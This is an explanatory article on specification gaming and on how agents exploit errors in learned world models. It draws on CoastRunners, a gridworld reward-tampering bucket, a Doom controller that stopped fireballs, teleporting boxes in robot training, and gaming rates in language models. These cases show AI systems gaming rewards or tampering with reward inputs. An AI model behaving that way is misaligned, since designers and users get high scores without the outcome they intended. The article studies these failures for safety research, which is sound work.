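# Are Agents with Learned World Models More or Less Prone to Specification Gaming?

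## What a learned world model is, and what counts as gaming a specification

Specification gaming is behaviour that scores well on the objective designers gave an AI system but misses what they wanted from it. A learned world model is a component that predicts what will happen if the system acts in a certain way. Some AI agents use one to plan or to practise, but many don't have one. A world model could make gaming worse, because an agent that can foresee the results of its actions may find a loophole it has never tried, and because the learned predictor can itself be wrong. It could also reduce gaming, because people can inspect a predictor that is separate from the rest of the agent, and could perhaps use it to specify what they want more accurately.

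### The agent and its score

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program, the agent, to act so as to collect a high numerical score. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) sets out the usual vocabulary. The agent acts on an environment, which is in some state at each time step (the positions of all the boats in a race, say). When the agent takes an action, such as steering left, the environment moves to a new state and a reward function returns a single number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. Very often the agent receives only part of the state, such as one camera image, and the policy has to work from the observations so far.

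Training aims at more than the next reward. Its target is the return, the sum of all rewards to come with the later ones marked down:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ is the reward for the next, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The discount factor sets how far ahead rewards matter, with an effective horizon of 1/(1−γ) steps. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) sets γ to 0.997 for its agent DreamerV3, which gives a horizon of about 333 steps. A reward 333 steps away still counts a little over a third as much as an immediate one.

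The value of a state is the expected return from that state under a given policy, and a value function is a learned estimate of it. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) treats every value function as an estimate because nobody can obtain the true one directly.

A model-free agent learns a policy, a value function or both directly from experience. In the basic procedure for learning values, the agent takes a step, then moves its value estimate for the state it left slightly towards the reward it received plus the discounted estimated value of the state it reached. Over many steps, high values spread backwards from rewarding states to the states that lead to them. The procedure doesn't involve predicting the next state.

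### What a world model predicts

A model-based agent adds that prediction as a separate part of its design. The term "world model" is used loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) notes that people apply it to learned simulators, video generators and systems that predict observations and actions together, and that even an ordinary policy can count as containing an implicit model of the world. In the narrower sense, a world model is a dynamics model, which takes the current situation and an action and predicts what comes next, often as a probability distribution. It is trained on records of situations, the agent's actions and what followed. To look several steps ahead, the agent feeds each prediction back into the model with a new action. The resulting sequence is called an imagined rollout, and any error in an early prediction is fed into the later steps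 too.

World models differ in what they predict. Some produce the next camera image. Others compress observations into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and predict how that list will change. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a DeepMind system whose latent state only has to support good predictions of reward, value and policy. It need not match the true state of the game or contain enough information to redraw the board. Some video predictors take no action as input. Zhu explains that such a model averages over whatever the people or machines in its training videos did, so on its own it gives an agent little help in choosing between actions.

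### Planning at decision time and training in imagination

An agent can use a world model by searching it for a plan each time it has to act. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) describes the simplest version, model-predictive control. A planner predicts the results of many candidate action sequences, each in a rollout of K steps, and scores each sequence by how close the predicted states come to the target. The agent carries out only the first actions of the best candidate, takes a new observation and plans again. Designers usually keep K small because each extra step takes more computation and lets prediction errors build up, and they rely on replanning to correct the course. But if K is 5 and the target is twenty steps away, no predicted state can reach the target. Of the factors tested in the paper, only a longer rollout extended the planner's range beyond ten steps.

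MuZero plans by tree search. One network turns recent observations into a latent state. A second takes that state and a candidate move and predicts the reward and the next latent state. A third estimates the value of each latent state and suggests which moves to explore. The search grows a tree of possible continuations, exploring the promising branches more often, and the agent then favours the first moves that the search visited most. MuZero ran 800 simulations per search in board games and 50 in Atari video games. Schrittwieser and colleagues never gave it the rules of Go, chess or shogi, yet it matched AlphaZero, an earlier program that had them.

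The other use is training in imagination, where the policy learns from experience generated by the model. DreamerV3 has a world model, a value function (its "critic") and a policy (its "actor"). Training starts from situations in the agent's recorded experience and rolls the world model forward for 16 imagined steps. A learned reward predictor assigns a reward to each step, the critic estimates the return after the sixteenth, and the training procedure adjusts the actor towards actions with higher imagined returns. In the real environment, the actor outputs an action without lookahead.

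Dreamer 4, presented in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), learned from a fixed set of recordings of the video game Minecraft and improved its policy entirely inside its world model. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds in the game this way, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Unlike DreamerV3, which keeps interacting with its environment during training and can use new experience to correct its model, Dreamer 4 had no such check until training ended.

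The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts model-predictive control, which does its computation when the agent acts, with Dreamer, which does it during training. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) uses the older names, decision-time planning and background planning, and groups both under "model exploitation". Wei and colleagues use that phrase only for a failure in which a policy takes advantage of the model's errors, which is the sense relevant to specification gaming.

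In practice the two uses overlap. MuZero trains its policy network to imitate the results of its own searches, and by the end of training it played Atari games well with a single simulation, which amounts to picking moves from the policy network alone. An agent trained this way could therefore keep using a trick that search found, even after it stops searching.

### The boat that would not race

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the standard example of gaming, in which OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the aim to be finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The researchers assumed the score would reflect the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly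 knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them just after they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

The game's score was the proxy reward, the number the agent received. The intended reward is the number that would have tracked what the researchers wanted, and in most real projects nobody has managed to write it down. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. It attributes the boat's behaviour to reward shaping, which gives an agent small rewards on the way to a goal so that it learns faster. Shaping can alter which policy is best unless each of these rewards equals the change in some measure of progress. Ignoring discounting,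 a boat that circled back to its starting point would then gain nothing, whereas the CoastRunners targets gave a reward on every lap of the lagoon.

Krakovna and colleagues attribute such cases to the specification rather than the learning algorithm, which worked correctly. They define "specification" broadly enough to include the training environment, so they count as specification gaming a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead exploited a simulator bug by hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground.

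Agents without a world model can also game a specification. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) rebuilt the boat race on a small grid, where the agent earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile clockwise. A performance function that the agent can't see counts its net clockwise progress round the track. Stepping back and forth on one arrow tile earns as much reward as driving laps, but makes no progress. The researchers trained two model-free agents, A2C and Rainbow, on this and similar grids. With some tuning, both learned to collect the visible reward quite well, but both did poorly on the hidden measure in the grids where it differed from the reward. Any effect of world models is therefore a change from a rate of gaming that is already above zero.

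Another grid in the suite shows reward tampering, a form of gaming in which the agent interferes with the process that computes its reward or with that process's inputs. The agent is supposed to water tomatoes, and its reward is the number that look watered. If it walks into a cell containing a bucket, every tomato looks watered, whether or not it is. The boat found an easy way to score points without changing the scoring rule or its inputs, whereas the bucket corrupts the inputs. An agent could also alter the rule itself. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, cite a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves, which a capable agent could in principle use to set its own score. Everitt and colleagues reserve "tampering" for influence on the reward process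 and exclude the mere gaming of a reward function, while Krakovna and colleagues treat tampering as one of the problems within specification gaming.

### Where the error can sit

The boat's behaviour came from one faulty part, the reward function. An agent with a world model has more parts that can be wrong. Suppose a Dreamer-style agent were learning the same race.

- **The dynamics model** might predict that the boat passes straight through a harbour wall, so that an impossible short cut looks fast.
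- **The reward function** might pay for targets and ignore laps, as it did in 2016.
- **The learned reward predictor** might expect points for hitting a buoy that merely resembles a target.
- **The value function** might overrate the lagoon, so that the agent heads there even when the targets in it pay little.

The reward function and the reward predictor are easy to confuse because designers sometimes learn the reward function too. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object. Its reward came from a model of human judgements, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping. The reward model served as the specification, and it misrepresented what people wanted. The reward predictor in DreamerV3 only predicts the output of an existing reward function, so a perfect predictor would reproduce every flaw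 in that function.

| Agent | Dynamics model | Reward function | Learned reward predictor | Value function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free (A2C, Q-learning) | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Model-predictive control with a written goal | Yes | Yes | No | Optional |
| MuZero | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The rows have exceptions. Some model-free methods, such as the basic policy-gradient algorithm REINFORCE, learn only a policy. A planner with a written goal can do without a reward predictor because it applies the goal directly to the states it imagines, but if it measures distance to the goal between latent states, it inherits any errors the compression introduced. Every row shares the reward function, and a world model introduces new sources of error without correcting any in the specification.

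### What "more prone" could mean

The most familiar reading of "prone" is frequency, meaning the share of tasks in which the agent games the objective. Most current measurements take this form, but they compare language models with one another, not agents that have a separate world model with agents that don't. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found gaming in every frontier model it tested across eight environments. In four pairs of open models, reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate by 32 to 170 percent. In a later count, reported in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), violations generally rose from one model release to the next until they dropped with GPT-6-Astra and Fable-5.1. Frequency also depends on the test. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted loopholes in 21 text games and found that a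 model's rate of hacking in one setting did not predict its rate in another.

On a second reading, the question is how much harm gaming does at equal skill. Skill has to be held fixed because, as Krakovna and colleagues observe, a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss. When Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's training objective with a model-free one and removed the search, the agent learned Ms. Pac-Man more slowly and ended with a much lower score. If the stronger agent in such a pair also gamed more, a comparison that didn't adjust for skill could not show whether the world model or the greater skill was the cause.

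An agent can also appear not to game a specification because it is too weak to score well. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models on the tomato grid, and two of OpenAI's smaller models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini, showed large gaps between the visible proxy reward and the hidden intended reward. Qwen3-235B-Instruct, an open Chinese model, scored 5.01 on both, well below the maximum. A fair test would compare agents that do equally well on the proxy reward and measure how much intended reward each loses. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* partly addresses this by reporting how often a model hacks separately from how often it wins without hacking.

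Another reading concerns whether someone notices the gaming before it does harm. The burning boat was easy to notice, but subtler cases are harder to detect. *SpecBench* (2026) cites a test on 517 records of agent behaviour, covering 54 categories of hack, in which GPT-5.2 detected only 63 percent of the hacks. World models could matter a good deal on this reading, depending on how the agent uses them. A decision-time planner produces a candidate plan before it acts, which a person or a program could check. DreamerV3's actor outputs one action at a time without producing such a plan.

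Which of two agents is more prone to gaming can depend on the reading used. Suppose a planning agent games 10 tasks in every 100, and a model-free agent of equal skill games 4. Reviewers stop nine of the planner's attempts before they run, but only one of the model-free agent's, so one gets through against three. The planner is then more prone by number of attempts but less prone by number that get past review. If the planner's one success deletes a customer database while the other agent's three only inflate a score, the planner is also worse by harm.

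## How planners exploit errors in their own models

The CoastRunners boat collected points that the game awarded, but an agent with a world model can also pursue points that exist only in its model's predictions. If the model wrongly predicts a high score for an odd manoeuvre, the planner will choose it, and the agent will score little or nothing in the real game. This is called model exploitation, and it can happen even with a perfect reward function.

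### Why search finds favourable errors

A world model learns from a limited record of situations and actions. Its predictions are usually good for cases close to that record and less reliable for cases further away. Suppose a robot's recordings show its gripper closing only when a mug sits between the fingers. With no data on what happens when the gripper closes beside the mug, the model might predict that the mug comes up anyway. Many of the action sequences that a planner compares are unlike anything in the recordings. Ranking them by predicted score favors plans that the model overrates over those it underrates. The planner cannot distinguish an overrated plan from a good one, because both have high scores.

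The effect is older than learned world models. Economists call it the winner's curse, because the highest bidder in an auction is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. The name that fits planners best is the optimiser's curse, which *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) credits to Smith and Winkler (2006).

A worked example shows its size. Suppose that a planner compares 1,000 plans whose true values follow a standard normal distribution, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The model's errors follow the same distribution and are independent of the true values. Then

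predicted value = true value + error

The variances of the true values and errors add, so predicted values have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is 3.24 on average, so the winning plan's predicted value is about 1.41 × 3.24 = 4.6 on average. Because true values and errors vary equally, about 2.3 of that is the plan's true value and the other 2.3 is error. Errors average zero across all 1,000 plans, but choosing the plan with the highest prediction favors plans with positive errors.

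Searching still helps in this example. A random plan would deliver 0 and the best of the 1,000 would deliver 3.24, so the planner gets about 70 percent of the best plan's value. More generally, if the errors have standard deviation σ, the chosen plan delivers a fraction 1/(1+σ²) of its predicted value.

| Plans compared | Size of errors (σ) | Predicted value of the chosen plan | Value it delivers |
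|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 10.3 | 1.0 |

A wider search delivers more here, though the shortfall grows with it. Larger errors raise the promise and lower the result.

*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how much the model overrates the chosen plan when the plans barely differ in reality. The overestimate is about σ√(2 ln N), where N is the number of plans and σ is the standard deviation of the model's errors across them. For 1,000 plans the formula gives 3.7σ, somewhat above the exact 3.2σ, because it is an approximation for large N. Its result grows slowly, rising by 41 percent from a thousand plans to a million. An error that is the same for every plan doesn't affect the choice, because it leaves their order unchanged.

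### Rare large errors, and errors that lean one way

The normal distribution makes very large errors extremely rare, but a world model could be accurate almost everywhere and wildly wrong in a few spots. Suppose that one plan in every hundred passes through such a spot and gains 10 points of predicted value. About ten of the 1,000 plans do so, and the winner is almost certain to be one of them, so the planner is in effect choosing among ten plans instead of a thousand. The winner's predicted value is about 12, but its actual value is about 1.1, less than half as much as before.

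If the model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error falls only slowly as the error gets larger, a wider search can make the result worse. The top score becomes almost entirely error, and the true value of the chosen plan falls back towards that of a random plan. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) derives the worst case when nothing is known about the errors except their standard deviation, σ. A planner that takes the best of N plans can overestimate its gain by as much as σ√(N−1). For 1,000 plans that is about 32σ, ten times the figure for normally distributed errors. The overestimate reaches this bound when the model overrates one plan relative to all the others and the planner chooses it.

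A model's errors can also be mostly too high or mostly too low. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered the actions in successful robot demonstrations, for instance by making the gripper let go too early, and ran the altered sequences in a simulator to see which ones failed. On one suite of tasks, a released model gave 79 percent of the 484 confirmed failures a value on the success side of the scale. On another suite, it rated nearly everything a failure, including 99.7 percent of the real successes. On both suites, the model could barely tell successes from failures. Xu and colleagues attribute this to training data that often contain only one action for each situation, so a model can fit the data without learning what a different action would have done. This is worse for a planner than plain optimism, because a planner has to compare different actions from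 the same situation.

According to *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026), good accuracy, good calibration and testing on held-out data do not rule out spurious gains from the winner's curse. These checks measure how well the model does on typical cases, which an optimiser seldom selects.

### Searching past the point of improvement

In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured the curse in a working planner. They used AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot crosses a maze. The planner refined its candidate actions in up to 90 small steps to reduce the predicted distance to the goal. At each of 720 points on the robot's routes, they executed the plans the search had reached after different numbers of steps, starting from the same state each time. The real error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 after 10 steps and 22.8 after 30, then rose to 23.4 after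 90. Meanwhile, the predicted error kept falling, and the gap between the two, which they call optimism, nearly doubled from 8.6 to 16.7.

Their explanation is that the planner changes its actions in the direction that lowers the predicted error fastest. Part of that change lowers the real error, and the rest increases how much the model underestimates it. When the planner can no longer lower the real error, it can still lower the predicted error by making the underestimate larger.

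Liu and colleagues then compared plans from different sources at 300 saved states, with eight plans per source at each state. A random choice among eight plans would pick the best one 12.5 percent of the time.

| Source of the plans | Average optimism | How often the model picked the best plan | Real error of the plan it picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded actions from similar situations | 1.9 | 27% | 30.1 |
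| Results of the full search | 17.4 | 12% | 24.3 |
| Proposals from a network trained on real trajectories | 1.2 | 22% | 23.0 |

The model ranked recorded actions fairly well, but it ranked the results of a long search no better than chance. The searched plans still did better in the maze than the recorded ones, which weren't aimed at the current goal. High optimism is a sign of model exploitation, but it doesn't prove that the planner would have done better without the search.

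A planner can also fail because it never tries a good plan. Jia and colleagues distinguished this from exploitation by using tasks with a known solution. If the model scores that solution above every plan the planner tried, the search missed it. If the model scores a failing plan at least as well as the solution, the model's scores are wrong. On PushT, in which a pusher slides a T-shaped block into position, the search caused 29 of 34 failures with one world model and 23 of 28 with another. On Metaworld, a set of tasks for a robot arm, the first model's scores were wrong in all 67 failures. The plans the planner ranked highest there typically led to outcomes 2.3 times as far from the goal as the model had predicted, by the planner's own measure.

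Extra search helped the first model on PushT but not on Metaworld. A search four times larger raised its successes on PushT from 62 to 70 out of 96. On Metaworld, the larger search found plans with better predicted scores in 108 of 112 tasks, but successes went from 45 to 43. The second model's successes on Metaworld rose from 27 to 34, but Jia and colleagues could not distinguish that rise from chance.

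PushT and Metaworld differ in more than the quality of the model, so to isolate its effect, Jia and colleagues kept the PushT tasks and the planner fixed and stored the first model's numbers less precisely. Misjudged plans accounted for 22 percent of failures at full precision, 80 percent at 6 bits per number, and 91 percent at 4 bits. Degrading the model was enough to change the planner's main failure from missing good plans to choosing overrated ones.

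### Errors that grow along a rollout

How fast errors build up over a rollout depends on the environment. Suppose a model misplaces an object by 1 millimetre at each step, and the dynamics multiply any error already present by a factor L. After K steps the error in millimetres can reach

1 + L + L² + … + L^(K−1)

If L is 1, as for an object sliding freely, the error is 10 mm after ten steps and 20 mm after twenty. If L is 1.2, as it might be for a pole starting to topple, the error is 26 mm after ten steps and 187 mm after twenty. If L is 0.8, as for a marble settling in a bowl, the error never exceeds 5 mm. A model with a given one-step accuracy can therefore be reliable over long rollouts in one environment and useless in another.

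The one-step error doesn't stay constant either. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, point out that a policy in training drifts towards actions missing from the model's data. In their example, a grasp succeeds in the model's imagined rollout but fails on the real robot. For their own model, a standard measure of the visual difference from the true recording rose from 0.047 over 128 frames to 0.063 over 256 and 0.091 over 512. Schiewer, Subramoney and Wiskott (2024), in *Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning*, put the practical limit on imagined rollouts for Dreamer-style models at around 15 to 20 steps, which fits the 16 that DreamerV3 uses. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) derives a "safe horizon" within which an agent can avoid a relaxed form of exploitation.

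But compounding error may not be the main obstacle. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two agents, TD-MPC2 and MR.Q, whose dynamics models are about equally accurate. Search helps TD-MPC2 substantially but not MR.Q, so something besides the accuracy of the dynamics must matter. One candidate is the value function that guides the search, since designers usually train it on the behaviour of a policy that doesn't search.

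### The Doom agent that stopped the fireballs

When a policy trains in imagination, the training process makes the same selection. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) reported a well-known early case in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, using a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters across a room throw fireballs at the player. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

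Ha and Schmidhuber recorded a player that moved at random. They used the recordings to train one network to compress each image and another to predict the next compressed image and whether the player would die. Together, the networks made a playable imitation of the game. They then evolved a small controller with about a thousand adjustable numbers entirely inside this imitation, keeping the versions that survived longest.

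In early experiments, the controller discovered a way of moving that kept the monsters from firing during some imagined rollouts. When a fireball began to form, the controller moved in a way that extinguished it. This does not work in the real Doom. Ha and Schmidhuber observe that the controller received the predictor's hidden state as an input, which is like letting a player read the game engine's memory. The controller could therefore learn which moves changed the hidden state so that the monsters became harmless.

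They tried to make cheating harder by raising the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into each predicted frame. The table gives average survival times with standard deviations.

| Temperature in training | Score in the imagined game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
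| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller had a nearly perfect imagined score but did slightly worse in the real game than random play. The difference from random play means little given the spread of scores, but the controller had clearly learned nothing useful. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that with so little randomness, the predictor never switched into the mode in which fireballs appear, whatever the controller did. The controller therefore didn't need the fireball trick to score well in the model. A policy can collect undeserved reward by steering the model into an error, or because the model has left out the danger.

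At a temperature of 1.15, the imagined game was harder than the real one, and the controller survived longer in the real game than in training. Raising the temperature to 1.30 lowered the average score again but made scores more consistent. Finding a good setting required testing in the real game, because the fault showed only there.

### When real experience corrects the model, and when it doesn't

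The Doom controller trained against a fixed model. An agent that keeps returning to the real environment should do better, because an exploit fails there and the failure becomes training data exactly where the model was wrong. Schiewer and colleagues observed this in a navigation task where entering a circular target gave the agent a reward of 1 and ended the episode. Their world model predicted the reward and the end of the episode separately, and the two predicted boundaries didn't quite coincide. In an imagined episode, the agent could therefore hover at the target's edge and collect the reward repeatedly without the episode ending. This resembled the boat circling in its lagoon, except that the real environment gave the reward only once.

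With an ordinary world model, such rollouts became rare after about 15,000 to 20,000 steps of real experience. They remained much more common in a version with a second, more abstract model, which treated eight ordinary actions as one. Schiewer and colleagues think the upper-level agent could propose abstract actions that matched no sequence in the training data. If so, real experience would not cover those actions, so nothing would correct the model's predictions about them.

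### The box that flew to the robot's hand

Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, encountered model exploitation on a much larger scale and used it to find faults. They wanted a Unitree G1 humanoid robot to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it off a table. They trained a video world model with 1.4 billion parameters, initially on 16.5 hours of recordings of the robot moving and handling things without a set task. A second network, trained on human labels, judged from each image whether the robot was doing the task. The policy then learned from scratch inside the world model, without human demonstrations.

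The policy exploited errors in the imagined physics. In one rollout it moved the hand into a lifting pose, and the box teleported into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and the box slid towards it as though pulled by an invisible force. The reward network was roughly correct in these cases, because an image of the robot holding the box should score well, but the predicted physics that led to the image was wrong.

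Amigo and colleagues looked for such faults in two ways. First, people wearing virtual-reality headsets explored the imagined world and noted where it behaved wrongly, and the team collected more data in those regions. People could do this because the model took high-level commands that they could reproduce with their own movements. Second, the team used reinforcement learning to train policies until the policies exploited the model, ran them on the real robot, and trained the model further on recordings of the results. Seven such rounds added between 0.19 and 1.00 hours of recordings each, for a total of 4.4 hours, which increased the original data by about a quarter. In the updated model, the box no longer teleported or slid across the table by itself.

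A policy trained in the patched model then lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts. A policy that imitated human demonstrations succeeded in 7, so the result is good but not far ahead of a method that never searches for reward. The images show that patching removed particular exploits, but the robot comparison doesn't include a policy trained in the unpatched model, so the effect of patching on the success rate is unknown. A variant that replaced the large model with a smaller Dreamer-style one never succeeded. On this task the smaller model made larger errors, and its predictions varied too little to reveal them.

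Amigo and colleagues saw a different kind of failure when they trained a four-legged robot to push a cube into a small football goal. Images of the cube in the goal earned a reward of 10, and other images that looked like part of the task earned less. They trained PPO, a widely used model-free algorithm, inside the same world model as their own method. With 64-step episodes, PPO learned to approach the cube and back away repeatedly, collecting rewards of 1. Much like the CoastRunners agent, it had found a repeatable way to collect rewards that the reward function really offered, and nothing in their account suggests that the model had the physics wrong. Doubling the length of the episodes stopped this behaviour, and PPO then reached the goal in 4 of 10 real attempts. Their own method reached it in 9 of 10 and didn't fall into the repetitive behaviour at either length.

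### How far imagined results depart from real ones

*DreamTrue* (2026) tested whether world models could predict the success rates of robot policies, using 240 recorded action sequences in simulated two-armed tasks. The baseline models' rollouts often showed a grasp succeeding when the actual grasp had failed. A straight line fitted to their predictions would assign a success rate of nearly 9 percent to a policy that never succeeds.

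*PlayWorld* (2026), by contrast, found a correlation of 0.88 between predicted and real success rates across a range of robot policies. It used its model to evaluate policies, which is a less demanding test than planning. A model's errors are much less likely to put bad policies at the top of the ranking if nobody has searched for policies that the model overrates. A model can therefore be useful for evaluating existing policies and still be unsafe to optimise against.

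*Dream-MPC* (2026) optimised against its model and found only small differences between predicted and actual returns when swinging up a two-link pendulum. The paper suggests that a short planning horizon and replanning at every step limited the errors. The pendulum is a favourable case because it is simple and the model fits it well, and the paper warns that models of other environments may be less accurate.

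Training in a flawed model can also improve performance on harder tasks. Jiang and colleagues started with a robot policy that had seen one demonstration per task and trained it inside a learned world model, with several precautions against the errors described above. Average success on a simulated benchmark rose from 40.5 to 69.5 percent. An earlier method with a weaker world model reached 50.9 percent and did not improve success on the benchmark's longest tasks.

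*When the World Model Lies* (Khassanov, 2026) reports the largest gap between imagined and real reward, but it is the weakest of the sources that report one. A DreamerV3 agent trained in a maze with very rare rewards imagined an average reward of 1.50 per step but received only 0.03, a ratio of 50. The gap almost disappeared when rewards were frequent. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and its figure for the combined effect of its proposed remedies is predicted rather than measured. The result fits the mechanism, but the ratio of 50 should be treated with caution.

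### Model-free agents overrate actions too

Agents without a world model can also suffer from the optimiser's curse. Q-learning, a model-free method, estimates the value of every action in every state. Each update assumes that the agent will take the best-looking action next, so it uses the largest of several noisy estimates. If a state offers ten actions that are all worth 0, and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the largest estimate will be about 1.5 on average. The agent then overvalues that state, and the error spreads back to earlier states as a real reward would.

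Acting in the real environment corrects this error too, because the agent tries the overrated action, receives less reward than expected and lowers its estimate. An agent that learns from a fixed set of recordings can't test the action, so it is in much the same position as the Doom controller.

Most agents with a world model also have a value function, so a gap between imagined and real returns may not come from errors in the dynamics model. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared the predicted return of executed plans with the return the agent later received. At the shortest horizon, every planner overestimated the return by 2.05 to 2.19. The paper's hypothesis was that a planner using gradients might exploit the model more than one using random samples, but the results gave no evidence of this. The paper attributes the overestimate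 shared by all the planners to the value function, which was deliberately trained to favour the upper end of the possible returns.

Bakshi and Bose eliminated errors in the dynamics by having their planner test its plans in the true simulator. Only the reward was learned, from people's choices between pairs of video clips. In one task, a robot arm had to open a drawer. The planner started with a policy that opened it in 10 of 10 runs, then searched for variations that scored higher on the learned reward. The reward model was trained on 300 comparisons by one of the researchers, whose choices matched the true ranking 97.6 percent of the time. With the weakest search, the drawer opened in all 20 runs. With stronger search, it stayed shut in all 20, although the same planner improved on the original policy when it used the true reward. Because the learned reward stood in for what the designers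 wanted, the planner was gaming its specification even though its model of the dynamics had no errors.

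## Whether exploiting a model is the same as gaming a reward

Bakshi and Bose's robot arm left the drawer shut because its learned reward was wrong, while the Doom controller died early in the real game because its world model was wrong. In each case, optimisation raised a score that no longer tracked what people wanted. The formal definitions of the two failures are almost identical, and one theorem covers both. However, when an agent acts on a wrong model, it observes outcomes that differ from the model's predictions, whereas a wrong reward conflicts only with the designers' intentions, which the agent doesn't observe.

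### Two scores that rank policies in opposite orders

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. It compares two reward functions in one environment, typically a proxy reward and the intended reward. For any policy A, let J₁(A) be its expected return under one reward function and J₂(A) its expected return under the other. The two reward functions are hackable if the available policies include a pair, A and B, for which

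J₁(A) > J₁(B) and J₂(A) < J₂(B)

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks the attic alone above the other two rooms together.

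*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies the same two inequalities to transition models. The reward function stays the same, and J₁ and J₂ are a policy's expected returns under two different dynamics, such as those of a learned model and the real environment. Suppose the cleaning robot has the right reward, but its model predicts that it can climb the attic stairs, when in reality it gets stuck. Cleaning the attic and then the bedroom has a predicted value of 2 and a real value of 0. Cleaning the kitchen has a predicted and real value of 1. The model is exploitable because it ranks the two policies in the wrong order.

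Both definitions depend only on how policies are ranked, so the size of the errors doesn't matter. A model that overrates every policy by 5 points predicts badly but isn't exploitable, while a very accurate model is exploitable if it reverses the order of two policies that are almost equally good. A pair can never be hackable or exploitable if it is equivalent, meaning both scores rank all the policies alike, or trivial, meaning one of the scores gives every policy the same value.

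### Why nearly every wrong model is exploitable

According to the paper's main result, all other pairs of models are exploitable on any policy set that contains an open set. A policy set contains an open set if it includes some policy and every policy with only slightly different action probabilities.

The proof uses small changes to a policy's action probabilities. For any policy, each model has a direction of change that raises its predicted value fastest. If the two models' directions differ, some small change raises one value and lowers the other, so the policies before and after that change are an inverted pair. Exploitation is therefore avoidable only if the directions match wherever both exist. Because a policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, a match throughout even a small region extends to the whole space of policies. The two models then rank all policies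 alike, so they are equivalent.

Restricting the policies to those within any fixed margin of the best one doesn't help, because that set still contains an open set. The same is true of the set of nearly deterministic policies.

Skalse and colleagues had already proved the corresponding result for rewards, but their proof relies on a policy's value being a weighted sum of rewards. The value isn't a weighted sum of transition probabilities, because changing one alters where the agent is likely to be at every later step. The 2026 proof works with the values directly, so it yields the older result as a special case.

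### Every exploit can be recast as a hack, but not the reverse

Suppose policy A is really better than policy B, but a faulty model ranks B higher. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows how to build a reward function that makes the same mistake in the real environment. For each state and action, the new reward is the number of times B takes that action in that state minus the number of times A does, with later visits discounted. B always scores higher than A under this reward. The construction reproduces only this one mistake, not the model's whole ranking, but it means that a wrong choice between two policies isn't enough to tell whether the model or the reward was at fault.

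The reverse conversion can fail. A machine with two buttons might have an intended reward of 1 point for each press of the left button and a proxy that rewards pressing the right one. Always pressing left and always pressing right then form an inverted pair. No faulty transition model could cause this mistake, because the reward depends only on which button is pressed, not on what happens next.

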